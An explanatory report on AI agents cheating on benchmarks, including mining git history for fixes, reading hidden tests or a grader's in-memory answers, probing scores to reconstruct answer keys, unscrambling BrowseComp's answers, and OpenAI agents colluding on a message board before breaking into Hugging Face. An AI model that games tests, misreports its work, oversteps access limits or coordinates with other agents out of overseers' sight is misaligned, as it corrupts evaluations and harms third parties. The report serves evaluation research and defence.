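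Some task descriptions made the fix easier to find by mentioning a pull request number, which an agent could search for in the commit history to find the commit with the fix. Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on the 300 tasks before and after removing the later commits, using the same harness each time. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, or 24 tasks. Kimi 2.6's score fell by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

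Each configuration was run only once, so a difference of two points could easily be noise. The direction is more convincing, since none of the eight models scored higher after the clean-up. If the clean-up had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, that would happen about once in 250 tries. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, more than the 4.3 it lost at its max setting when Cursor sealed both routes on the same benchmark. The harnesses differ too much for a direct comparison, but history mining may be more common than the 9% of trajectories seen in an open environment, because an agent with web access has less need of the `.git` folder.

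Zheng and colleagues used a prompt that prohibited network access and changes to the test files. It did not prohibit reading the history, so the agents that read it broke no stated rule.

In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on a Windows software library also searched by number, running `git log --grep="8486"` to find out what pull request 8486 was. As printed, the command has no `--all`, so in a properly rewound repository it would search only past commits. It is still a targeted search for something connected with the fix, whether or not the fix itself could be found there.

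These leaks persisted after the official repair. SWE-bench's maintainers made a further clean-up in early 2026, but Cursor's copies of the containers dated from before the first one. SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the benchmark's original set-up restores the files to an earlier state but leaves the full history in place. The center patched its own copy and warned that the official containers in the framework it used might still expose the history. A score on either benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which containers produced it. Blocking the history does not always stop agents from finding the fix, and agents in one of the Qwen team's training runs worked around the block.

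### Private code has a history too

Agents can look up fixes on the web when a project is public, but the leak through Git works just as well on a company's own code. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, built a benchmark from ten of its own merged pull requests. An employee noticed that one Composer 2.5 solution looked suspiciously like the original. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes the audit that followed, which covered 339 attempts by 38 combinations of model, settings and harness.

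All 339 agents ran Git commands, most often `git log`, but only 49 (about 14%) retrieved the solution. Of these, 32 reused it directly and 17 read it and relied on it without copying. An evaluator who looked only for Git commands would have flagged every run, including the 290 in which the agent never retrieved the solution.

Retrieval also varied widely between models. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 cases, in only 30 attempts. It went beyond the local history and searched GitHub in ten attempts, and Composer 2.5 did so in two. One Grok agent searched GitHub, tried several local branches, downloaded the branch with the solution and read its files.

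After Superconductor removed the later commits and blocked GitHub, it re-ran the benchmark and replaced the contaminated results. Grok 4.5 at its highest setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth. Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. With only ten tasks, the exact places mean little, but a customer who chose the top agent in the first ranking would have picked one that had often copied the answers. The re-run contained no sign of later commits, and only two agents tried to download more history after finding it cut off.

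### Isn't reading history just good engineering?

Programmers read a project's history to learn why a line exists, when a bug appeared and how somebody fixed a similar one. An agent that never did this would be worse at the job. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) contains the best example supporting this objection, although the paper presents the case as a leak.

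One study collected 112 old security bugs and normally gave agents a repository with no history, but left the full history in place for a case study. The bug was in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the bug report called it a regression of issue 56, meaning that an earlier problem had come back. The agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, ran a single `git log` query for that issue number to see how the developers had dealt with it. It opened the commit it found, which contained exactly the change that the official fix for the current bug makes. The agent's own edits followed that commit almost line by line and passed both the security test and the developers' own test.

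Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy that a human developer would also have followed, and they blame the benchmark. They are right about the agent, but whether the benchmark was at fault depends on when the commit was made, which they don't say. No developer facing the bug for the first time could have read a commit made after it. If the commit was older than the bug, any developer could have read it, and the agent was doing what the bug report suggested. An evaluator might still want to hide an older commit to test whether a model can work out a fix from scratch, but that is a narrower skill than maintaining software.

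The other example is harder to defend as research into a project's history. The task was to fix a bug in xz, a Go package for compressed files, and the agent had web tools because Claude Code turns them on by default. The agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official patch. Eleven turns later, it reported success and cited the page.

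Applying an existing fix could be sensible at work, since a company would rather have its agent use a published fix than write a new one. In the Composer 2.5 run that alerted Superconductor, the agent reasoned that the requested feature already existed on the main branch, found the commit and applied it, which would probably be welcome if the request were real.

In a benchmark, though, the same behaviour changes what the score means. People use these benchmarks to predict how a model will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and for those there is no later commit to find. A model that passes by copying may be excellent at finding published fixes, but people read its score as a measure of how well it writes them. CAISI at NIST adds that loopholes effectively penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of their instructions. Superconductor's first ranking penalised GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's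 Codex harness in this way. GPT-5.4 had no contaminated runs, yet Grok 4.5 ranked above it until the later commits were removed.

Jain accepts part of the objection. He does not want every evaluation to remove internet access or the project's history, since some are meant to test how well an agent uses the context of a real project. He asks evaluators to decide which ability they want to measure and to say how they set up the test. Evaluators can keep the fix out of the history without removing all of it. Superconductor removed only the commits made after the starting point, so its agents could still study the project's past. Cursor's sealed harness removes the whole history, which is simpler to get right but takes away something that real programmers have.

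## How do agents get at hidden tests, grader code and reference answers inside the sandbox?

Deleting later commits and blocking the network, as Cursor did, still leaves one source of answers, the grader. It needs the tests or the correct answers, and it usually has to run the agent's code as well. If that code runs on the same computer that holds the tests or answers, it may be able to read them.

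### Why running the agent's code is the weak point

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which asks for every second letter, returns `"ace"`. The hidden tests contain the string `"ace"`, so an agent that has seen them can make the language return it for that one input without building the feature.

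Adding the tests only after the agent has finished, as Terminal-Bench does, stops the agent from reading them while it works. But the grader runs the agent's program with the tests present, so an agent could write a program that searches for them during grading. Any files, tools and background processes that the agent left behind also remain. In one attack that Houlamy and colleagues describe, an agent replaced a download tool that the test set-up used later, and the replacement installed a test runner that always reported success.

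The comparison covers four benchmarks and two general systems for running evaluations, METR's Task Standard and Inspect AI. All six separate the agent from the grader to some degree, but the agent's work can still affect the grading.

| System | Where grading happens | What the agent's work can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | In the agent's container | Files, tools and processes that the tests use |
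| SWE-Lancer | On the agent's machine | The same |
| METR Task Standard | In the agent's container, under another user account | Whatever the accounts don't protect |
| Inspect AI | Outside the sandbox, but usually running the agent's code inside it | Files, tools and processes in the sandbox |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | In a separate environment, after adding the agent's patch | Any file that the patch adds |
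| SWE-bench | In a fresh container, after adding the agent's patch | The test log that contains the verdict |

Running the agent's code under a separate user account lets file permissions protect the grading files. In *Multi-step SWE*, that account can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward file. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* argues for giving agents unrestricted access while they work, because permission limits make tasks harder in uninteresting ways. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by applying the restrictions only when grading starts.

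Weak graders are common. According to Houlamy and colleagues, an automated auditor named BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* cites another audit that demonstrated hacks for over 15% of the tasks in five terminal benchmarks. Both audits searched for flaws, so they show what an agent could exploit but not how often agents do so unprompted.

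### Answers left in files

CAISI found that a flag had accidentally been left in a task's configuration file in its copy of Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark. The agents could open the file, and some found the flag. CAISI doesn't name the models or say how they found the file. Searching every file for text in the flag's format is a normal thing to try in such an exercise, so finding the flag doesn't show that the agents were looking for the evaluator's own copy. But as with o1-preview's flag, a success obtained this way isn't evidence of hacking skill.

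CAISI also found that agents try unintended routes much more often than they succeed. All 14 models in one of its analyses tried to guess the flag on at least one of Cybench's 40 tasks, for example by combining words from the description. Some did this in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. An evaluator who counted only successful shortcuts would miss all of these attempts, although guessing is not itself a search for reward information.

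*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) lists reading the tests and finding a hidden solution as two common hacks on coding benchmarks. An agent that finds only the tests still has to write something that passes them, but it can ignore any case they don't cover.

In June 2026, METR reported a case that probably took more effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one of METR's tasks. METR doesn't describe the method, but code is generally hard to hide on a machine that an agent controls. If the agent has to run a program, the program's instructions must be on the machine in some form, and standard tools can turn many compiled programs back into roughly readable code.

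### Answers in the grader's memory

Even if no file contains the answer, the grader may have it in memory. A very simple grader might work like this:

```
expected = correct_answer(x)
result = agent_program(x)
passed = (result == expected)
```

The first line calculates the right answer, the second runs the agent's program and the third compares the program's output with that answer. While the agent's program runs, `expected` is already in memory. Python lets a running function inspect the functions that called it, which helps programmers trace errors. If everything runs in one process, the agent's program can inspect the grader's function, read `expected` and return it. Swapping the first two lines would prevent this, but the agent's program could still, for example, replace `correct_answer` with a function of its own.

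o3 used this route in METR's graphics-chip task, one of the cases METR published in June 2025. In another, a model replaced the evaluator with a dummy that accepted every submission. That is altering the grader rather than reading it, but both hacks were possible because the agent's code could reach the grader.

On some tasks, such hacks were the usual outcome. Rogero reprints a METR test of different prompts in which the model hacked in 80% of runs under the original wording. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 hacked in all ten runs of a task about optimising model training from RE-Bench, one of the task sets METR uses. The replication was a one-week course project with a language model as the judge, and ten runs of one task can't provide a general rate, but they make it unlikely that METR had seen a rare accident. That summer,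 METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that this review also detected many cases of cheating.

### Submissions that bring information back

If an agent's program reads the hidden tests during final grading, the program can use what it finds, but the agent learns nothing because its run is over. Some tasks also allow intermediate submissions so that the agent can check its progress. For each of these, the grader runs the program next to the hidden tests and sends back a result that the agent can use as it continues working.

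METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR doesn't say how the information got back to the model. If a grader returns a submitted program's output or error messages, the program can copy the tests into them.

A score alone can reveal the answers to a hidden test. Suppose the test has 20 yes-or-no questions and the grader returns only the number of correct answers. An agent can answer "no" to all of them, then change one answer at a time and resubmit. If the score rises, the answer to that question is "yes", and if it falls, the answer is "no". After 21 submissions, the agent has the complete answer key without opening any files. METR's use of the word "exploits" suggests that Sol did something more direct than this.

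Agents can use intermediate scores legitimately, as programmers do when they run tests, see what fails and try again. Removing the scores makes the task less realistic. Evaluators could keep some of the benefit by returning less detail or by using different tests for the intermediate and final scores.

### Opus 4.6 and the early version of MirrorCode

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. Epoch AI believes the most complex tasks would take a human engineer months, so stealing the expected outputs could save an agent a lot of work.

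According to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, quoted by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. The figure counts hacking attempts whether or not they worked. Rogero adds that the model tried various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

Epoch AI says the released version offers no way to cheat, and Houlamy and colleagues note that it compares the outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. At least some of the tasks can be done without cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Opus 4.7 may have seen gotree's public code in training, though Epoch AI found that memorisation did not seem to dominate the results.

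For the same risk report, METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and also examined agents' apparent successes on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to.

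The 16% does not by itself show that difficulty makes agents cheat more. Suppose an agent passes by cheating in 5% of its runs, regardless of difficulty. On easy tasks, where it passes honestly in 80% of runs, cheating accounts for about 6% of its successes. On hard tasks, where it passes honestly in only 20%, cheating accounts for 20% of them. The share of successes that come from cheating more than triples, even though the agent cheats no more often. But that share is what matters when interpreting a benchmark score, and it is likely to be highest on tasks the model can barely solve.

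### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

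METR uses more than a hundred software tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

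Before fitting the curve, METR looks for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers decide how to re-score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected the highest rate of cheating of any public model that it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, so the category is wider than searching for answers. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

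| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because the horizon depends heavily on results from the longest tasks. As an illustration, if b is 0.5 in the formula above, a 45% success rate on 16-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 11 hours, while an 80% success rate gives 256 hours. Re-scoring some runs on long tasks can therefore multiply the horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

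METR wants to know how often Sol would succeed without cheating, but it can't learn this from runs in which Sol cheated. Suppose Sol makes 60 runs on a group of long tasks. It passes 20 honestly, fails 10 honestly and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 67% if it discards them and 83% if it counts them as successes.

Counting Sol's cheating runs as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Cursor's experiment suggests that this can happen often, since Opus 4.8 looked up the fixes for some bugs but could apparently have solved about three in four of them without doing so. The standard method is still a reasonable way to measure how often an agent completes tasks within the rules.

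Counting the runs as successes assumes that Sol could have solved the task in each one. The problem is worst on long tasks, because copying an expected answer takes about as much work for a 200-hour task as for a two-hour one. If the answer is available, Sol's success rate may not fall to 50% anywhere in the range that METR can test.

Discarding the runs where Sol cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well in them as in the others. If Sol tends to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

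All three results also depend on METR catching the cheating, because a hack that nobody notices counts as a success. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the cheating had made METR's main test too uncertain to decide a safety question, it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be about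 confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI and METR to detect. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. In that case, the time horizon estimate would look precise again but would count hidden cheating as skill.

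METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and some that take people far longer than those in the original set, in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks raise the limit of what METR can measure, but they don't settle how to score a run in which the agent cheated.

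### Do the newest models still do it?

Recent tests suggest that some models released since September 2026 cheat much less than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a planted shortcut. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, and nearly all of the cheating occurred in two environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%.

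peralice first took the flagged runs for grading errors, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code, enough to change what the solutions did. In one environment, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A low rate on a test that the model recognises may therefore not carry over to other work. Fable 5.2 also exploited a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, doing an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader metered. peralice calls all of these results very tentative.

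The spread between companies may be larger. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Besides attempts to fool a grader, Gray Swan counts behavior such as that of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using.

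Neither test measures how often a model searches for hidden tests or a grader's stored answers. Evaluators plant honeypots where an agent is likely to come across them, whereas o3 had to trace its way into the grader's memory. A model that declines an obvious shortcut might still look for a less obvious one when stuck on a hard task.

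## How do agents with web access find a benchmark's answer key?

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers online even if the evaluator keeps them out of the sandbox. Sometimes an ordinary search on a question's subject returns a page that contains the question and its answer. In that case the agent has found the answer by chance, even if it then copies it. At other times, the agent works out that the question comes from a benchmark and searches for the answer key.

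### Answers that turn up in an ordinary search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI call the leak search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), they tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (hard science questions). They gave the agents the same prompts as models without web access, and counted a question as contaminated if an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face.

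Each agent did so for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, about 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions. Hugging Face restricts access to the official HLE dataset, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one run, the agent compared its own answer with the one in an open copy and submitted the copy's answer.

Contaminated questions might be easier than others, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, but only on the questions for which an agent had found a copy. On HLE, the agent Sonar Pro had found copies of 84 questions. A 15-point drop on those is about 13 answers, or half a percentage point on the whole benchmark. NIST later cited the 15% as a drop in the models' performance without saying that it applied only to contaminated questions, which makes the effect look about 30 times larger.

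Han and colleagues argue that such leaks can decide which model leads HLE, citing the 2.2-point gap between o3 and o4-mini as an example of a narrow margin. A half-point effect wouldn't close that gap, but the true effect may be larger because their check only recognised copies on Hugging Face whose address included the benchmark's name. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when they limited the agents to pages older than the benchmark. Some of the excluded pages may have contained answers, but others may have been legitimate sources.

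A high leak rate doesn't always raise the score much. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could evidently answer most of the questions without the leaked pages.

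Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. That would be about six questions, but their detector found an explicit answer for only three. They also treat benchmark-related addresses in the search results as a sign that the agent was looking for the benchmark, but a search engine can return an exam website to an agent that searched only for symptoms. The agent's query and reasoning are better evidence of what it was looking for.

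### Why OpenAI scrambles BrowseComp's answers

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions that require an agent to find obscure information online. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the answers are short and easy to check, and that the question writers confirmed that existing models, including ChatGPT with browsing, could not find them. Agents need web access to take the test, so they can often reach pages where people have posted the answers.

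OpenAI published the questions, the answers and the grading code. If the answers were in plain text, they could end up in training data by accident, because developers collect text from the web automatically. Search engines could also index them and return them to an agent that had only looked up the subject of a question. Scrambling the text prevents both accidents. But anyone who runs the benchmark has to unscramble the data, so OpenAI also had to publish how to do it.

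The method is XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If part of an answer is 0110 and the key is 1011, the scrambled version is 1101. Applying the same key to 1101 gives 0110 again.

*Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that BrowseComp's decryption key comes from a password that OpenAI stores in the same row of the file as the scrambled question and answer. The password is also a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove a benchmark from their training data. A program that collects web pages in bulk won't apply the key, but anyone who wants the answers can do so with a few lines of public code.

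Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which the uploaders had removed the canary string, which weakens even the protection against accidents. Some newer benchmarks use weaker scrambling than BrowseComp. *WebForge* (2026), a set of tasks on simulated websites, stores its answers in Base64, a standard text encoding that can be decoded without a key. It also has decoy codes for agents that make common mistakes, but its data file lists them under "deceptive_codes" and the real answers under "ground_truth".

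### How Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answers

In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp and unscrambled its answers. The model ran as a team of agents, in which one divided up the work and others searched the web, opened pages and ran code.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, a news report on Anthropic's account, the model searched honestly at first. In one run, it processed about 30 million tokens from dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself, which was so specific that it seemed contrived. The model considered that the question might come from an exam, or might be unanswerable and meant to test whether an AI would admit that it couldn't find an answer.

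The model then went through benchmarks by name. It suspected GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but ruled it out after checking 122 of its questions. Eventually it sent other agents to find BrowseComp and learn how its answers were scrambled. The public code contained the method and the password, and the model wrote its own program to apply them.

The model's web tool could not read the format of the official data file, so the model looked for another copy and found one on Hugging Face. It unscrambled all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one. In this run it confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search, but in another run it submitted the unscrambled answer directly.

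Those were the only two successes. The model tried the same approach in 16 other runs and failed. flyingpenguin reports that login requirements stopped six attempts and file formats stopped three. In four runs, the model gave up on working out the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer.

Anthropic considers this the first documented case of a model identifying an unnamed benchmark and then solving the evaluation itself. Earlier web agents had also copied answers from benchmark datasets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) mentions some that noted they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems". Those agents seem to have recognised the benchmark when they reached its page, whereas Opus suspected from the question alone that it came from a benchmark.

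flyingpenguin objects to the word "decrypted", since the model applied a short public function with a key stored beside the data. This is a fair criticism of the description, and unscrambling the answers was probably the easiest step. The more unusual steps were identifying the benchmark and finding another copy when the official file was unreadable. flyingpenguin also considers the search for another copy the interesting part.

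### What the search cost and what it did to the score

The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) says agents begin to recognise the test after about 30 million tokens, but that figure comes from a single run and is not a general threshold.

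The effect on the score was small. Anthropic improved its cheating detection and flagged 11 unintended solutions it had missed among the multi-agent team's answers. It blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The model got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Opus worked as a single agent, Anthropic flagged three solutions and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

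Only two runs recovered the key, so at least nine of the team's 11 flagged solutions came from other leaks. Those 11 solutions out of 1,266 correspond to 0.87%, and the single agent's 3 correspond to 0.24%. The Decoder reports these percentages as the rates of attempts like those of the 18 runs. Because they count flagged solutions, they don't show that working as a team made Opus more likely to look for the key.

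The corrections were larger for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores Anthropic lowered by 0.55 points with a team of agents and 0.71 points with a single agent.

### Other agents on BrowseComp

Later evidence suggests that some agents depend on leaked answers much more than Opus 4.6 did. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) examined five open agents. They counted a leak when an agent's search or page request targeted benchmark material and a model judged that the returned content closely matched the question. They then blocked known answer sources, such as Hugging Face datasets and GitHub repositories, as well as searches that named a benchmark.

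| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy in those runs | Accuracy on the same questions with leaks blocked | Drop in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |

With leaks blocked, Agents-A1's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, below the 61.6% of Pang and colleagues' own model. They had an interest in that result, but the size of the drop is plausible, because losing 45 points on 11.2% of the questions should lower the overall score by about five points.

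Once the leaks were gone, Agents-A1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse on the affected questions than on the benchmark as a whole. This is consistent with agents looking up the benchmark when a question is hard. Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1 showed the opposite, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the transcripts show whether an agent found the answer by chance or searched for it deliberately, which the rates don't show. One agent reasoned that its question was probably from a benchmark and searched for the exact wording. It found a record with the answer, although it had already got the same answer from independent sources. Another agent guessed which benchmark its question came from and downloaded the data file. A third found a GitHub discussion about a mistake in the official answer and adopted the correction, but the grader marked its submission wrong. A successful search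 or a correct score doesn't prove that the leak made the difference.

These agents often didn't need to unscramble the answers, because other people had posted readable copies. Agents can also find readable answers to benchmarks outside question answering. *CTFusion* (2026) describes an agent working on a capture-the-flag benchmark from New York University (NYU) that installed a public Python package, `nyuctf`, which gave it direct access to every flag.

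Even with every copy blocked, BrowseComp would still partly test what a model already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions without web access. A model that remembers a likely answer can use the web just to check it.

### Did Opus break a rule?

According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. The task was to find an answer on the web, and Opus found it there. Anthropic did acknowledge that the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task. Rogero describes the case as part of an escalating pattern that later included the attack on Hugging Face.

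Using the key would still count as cheating under NIST's standard, which is based on the evaluator's intent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) likewise classes copying the upstream fix for a coding task as a hack, while accepting that it "violates no explicit rule". Anthropic follows the same principle in its scoring, having corrected the results and called the system that flagged them a "cheating detection pipeline". The remaining disagreement is about what the behaviour shows about the model.

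The lack of a rule is a weaker defence than it first appears, because Opus looked for the list of answers on the suspicion that it was being tested, and copying from a key defeats the purpose of a test of web research. If Opus had thought the question was a real request, a published list of answers would have been an odd but legitimate source. In its favour, Opus only suspected a test when it began looking, and in one of the two successful runs it confirmed the answer independently, as a real user would want.

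An explicit ban on looking up the answer key would make a later case easier to judge, but it would not guarantee a valid score. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, do not accept such instructions as a control, because the evaluator would be relying on the tested system to obey. They recommend reviewing the transcript of each run, since a benchmark with no leaks at release can have a readable copy online a week later.

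## What were OpenAI's agents looking for when they broke into Hugging Face?

Claude Opus 4.6 got BrowseComp's answers from public web pages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's private systems while looking for information about their test. By then, many of them could already produce the exact text the test asked for, so it isn't obvious what they still needed.

### What an ExploitGym task asks for

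The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent gets the program's code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may do no more than crash the program, and the agent has to develop it into an exploit, an attack that runs commands the attacker has no right to run. The flag is stored where only such commands can reach it.

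To pass the published benchmark, an agent must submit the right flag and get it by exploiting the flaw named in the task. A second AI agent reads the trajectory and judges whether the exploit used that flaw or an easier way in. In the tests by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of those runs passed this check.

Some of the tasks may be impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program doesn't always let an attacker take control of it. The benchmark's developers don't have a working exploit for every task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models before the incident.

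### How the agents got to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It ran both without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone, but they could install software packages from a shared internal server.

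Agents had been leaving one another notes on this server since May, when the research model was still in training. In one early note, an agent asked for a file that its task required but it couldn't reach. The next day, another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, reasoning that the exercise might have come from there. These agents were looking for missing task materials rather than answers.

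In early July, heavy traffic from agents brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. In its technical report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about the message board. The agents soon built another one.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 | Agents regain internet access, and one starts the main message board by asking for help with a task it considers impossible |
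| 9 | Agents on the board organise joint projects to fool the grader |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 | Many agents stop running at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators, while others get further into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
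| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 | OpenAI connects it to its own agents, a day after a security alert |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than 6% of them used the board.

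Most of the agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it let them reason for longer, which gave them more time to look for another way to pass tasks they couldn't solve.

The agent that started the main board had been given the task of exploiting a flaw in a program that decompresses data. It worked out that the program discarded the flawed code's output without using it, so the flaw could not lead to the flag. It then asked whether anyone had an idea.

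### Why the flag was not enough

Within an hour of that first message, another agent suggested that the flags could be calculated from public information about the benchmark. Later, an agent obtained the real flag for its task and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The agents could now produce the flag for any task without attacking the program.

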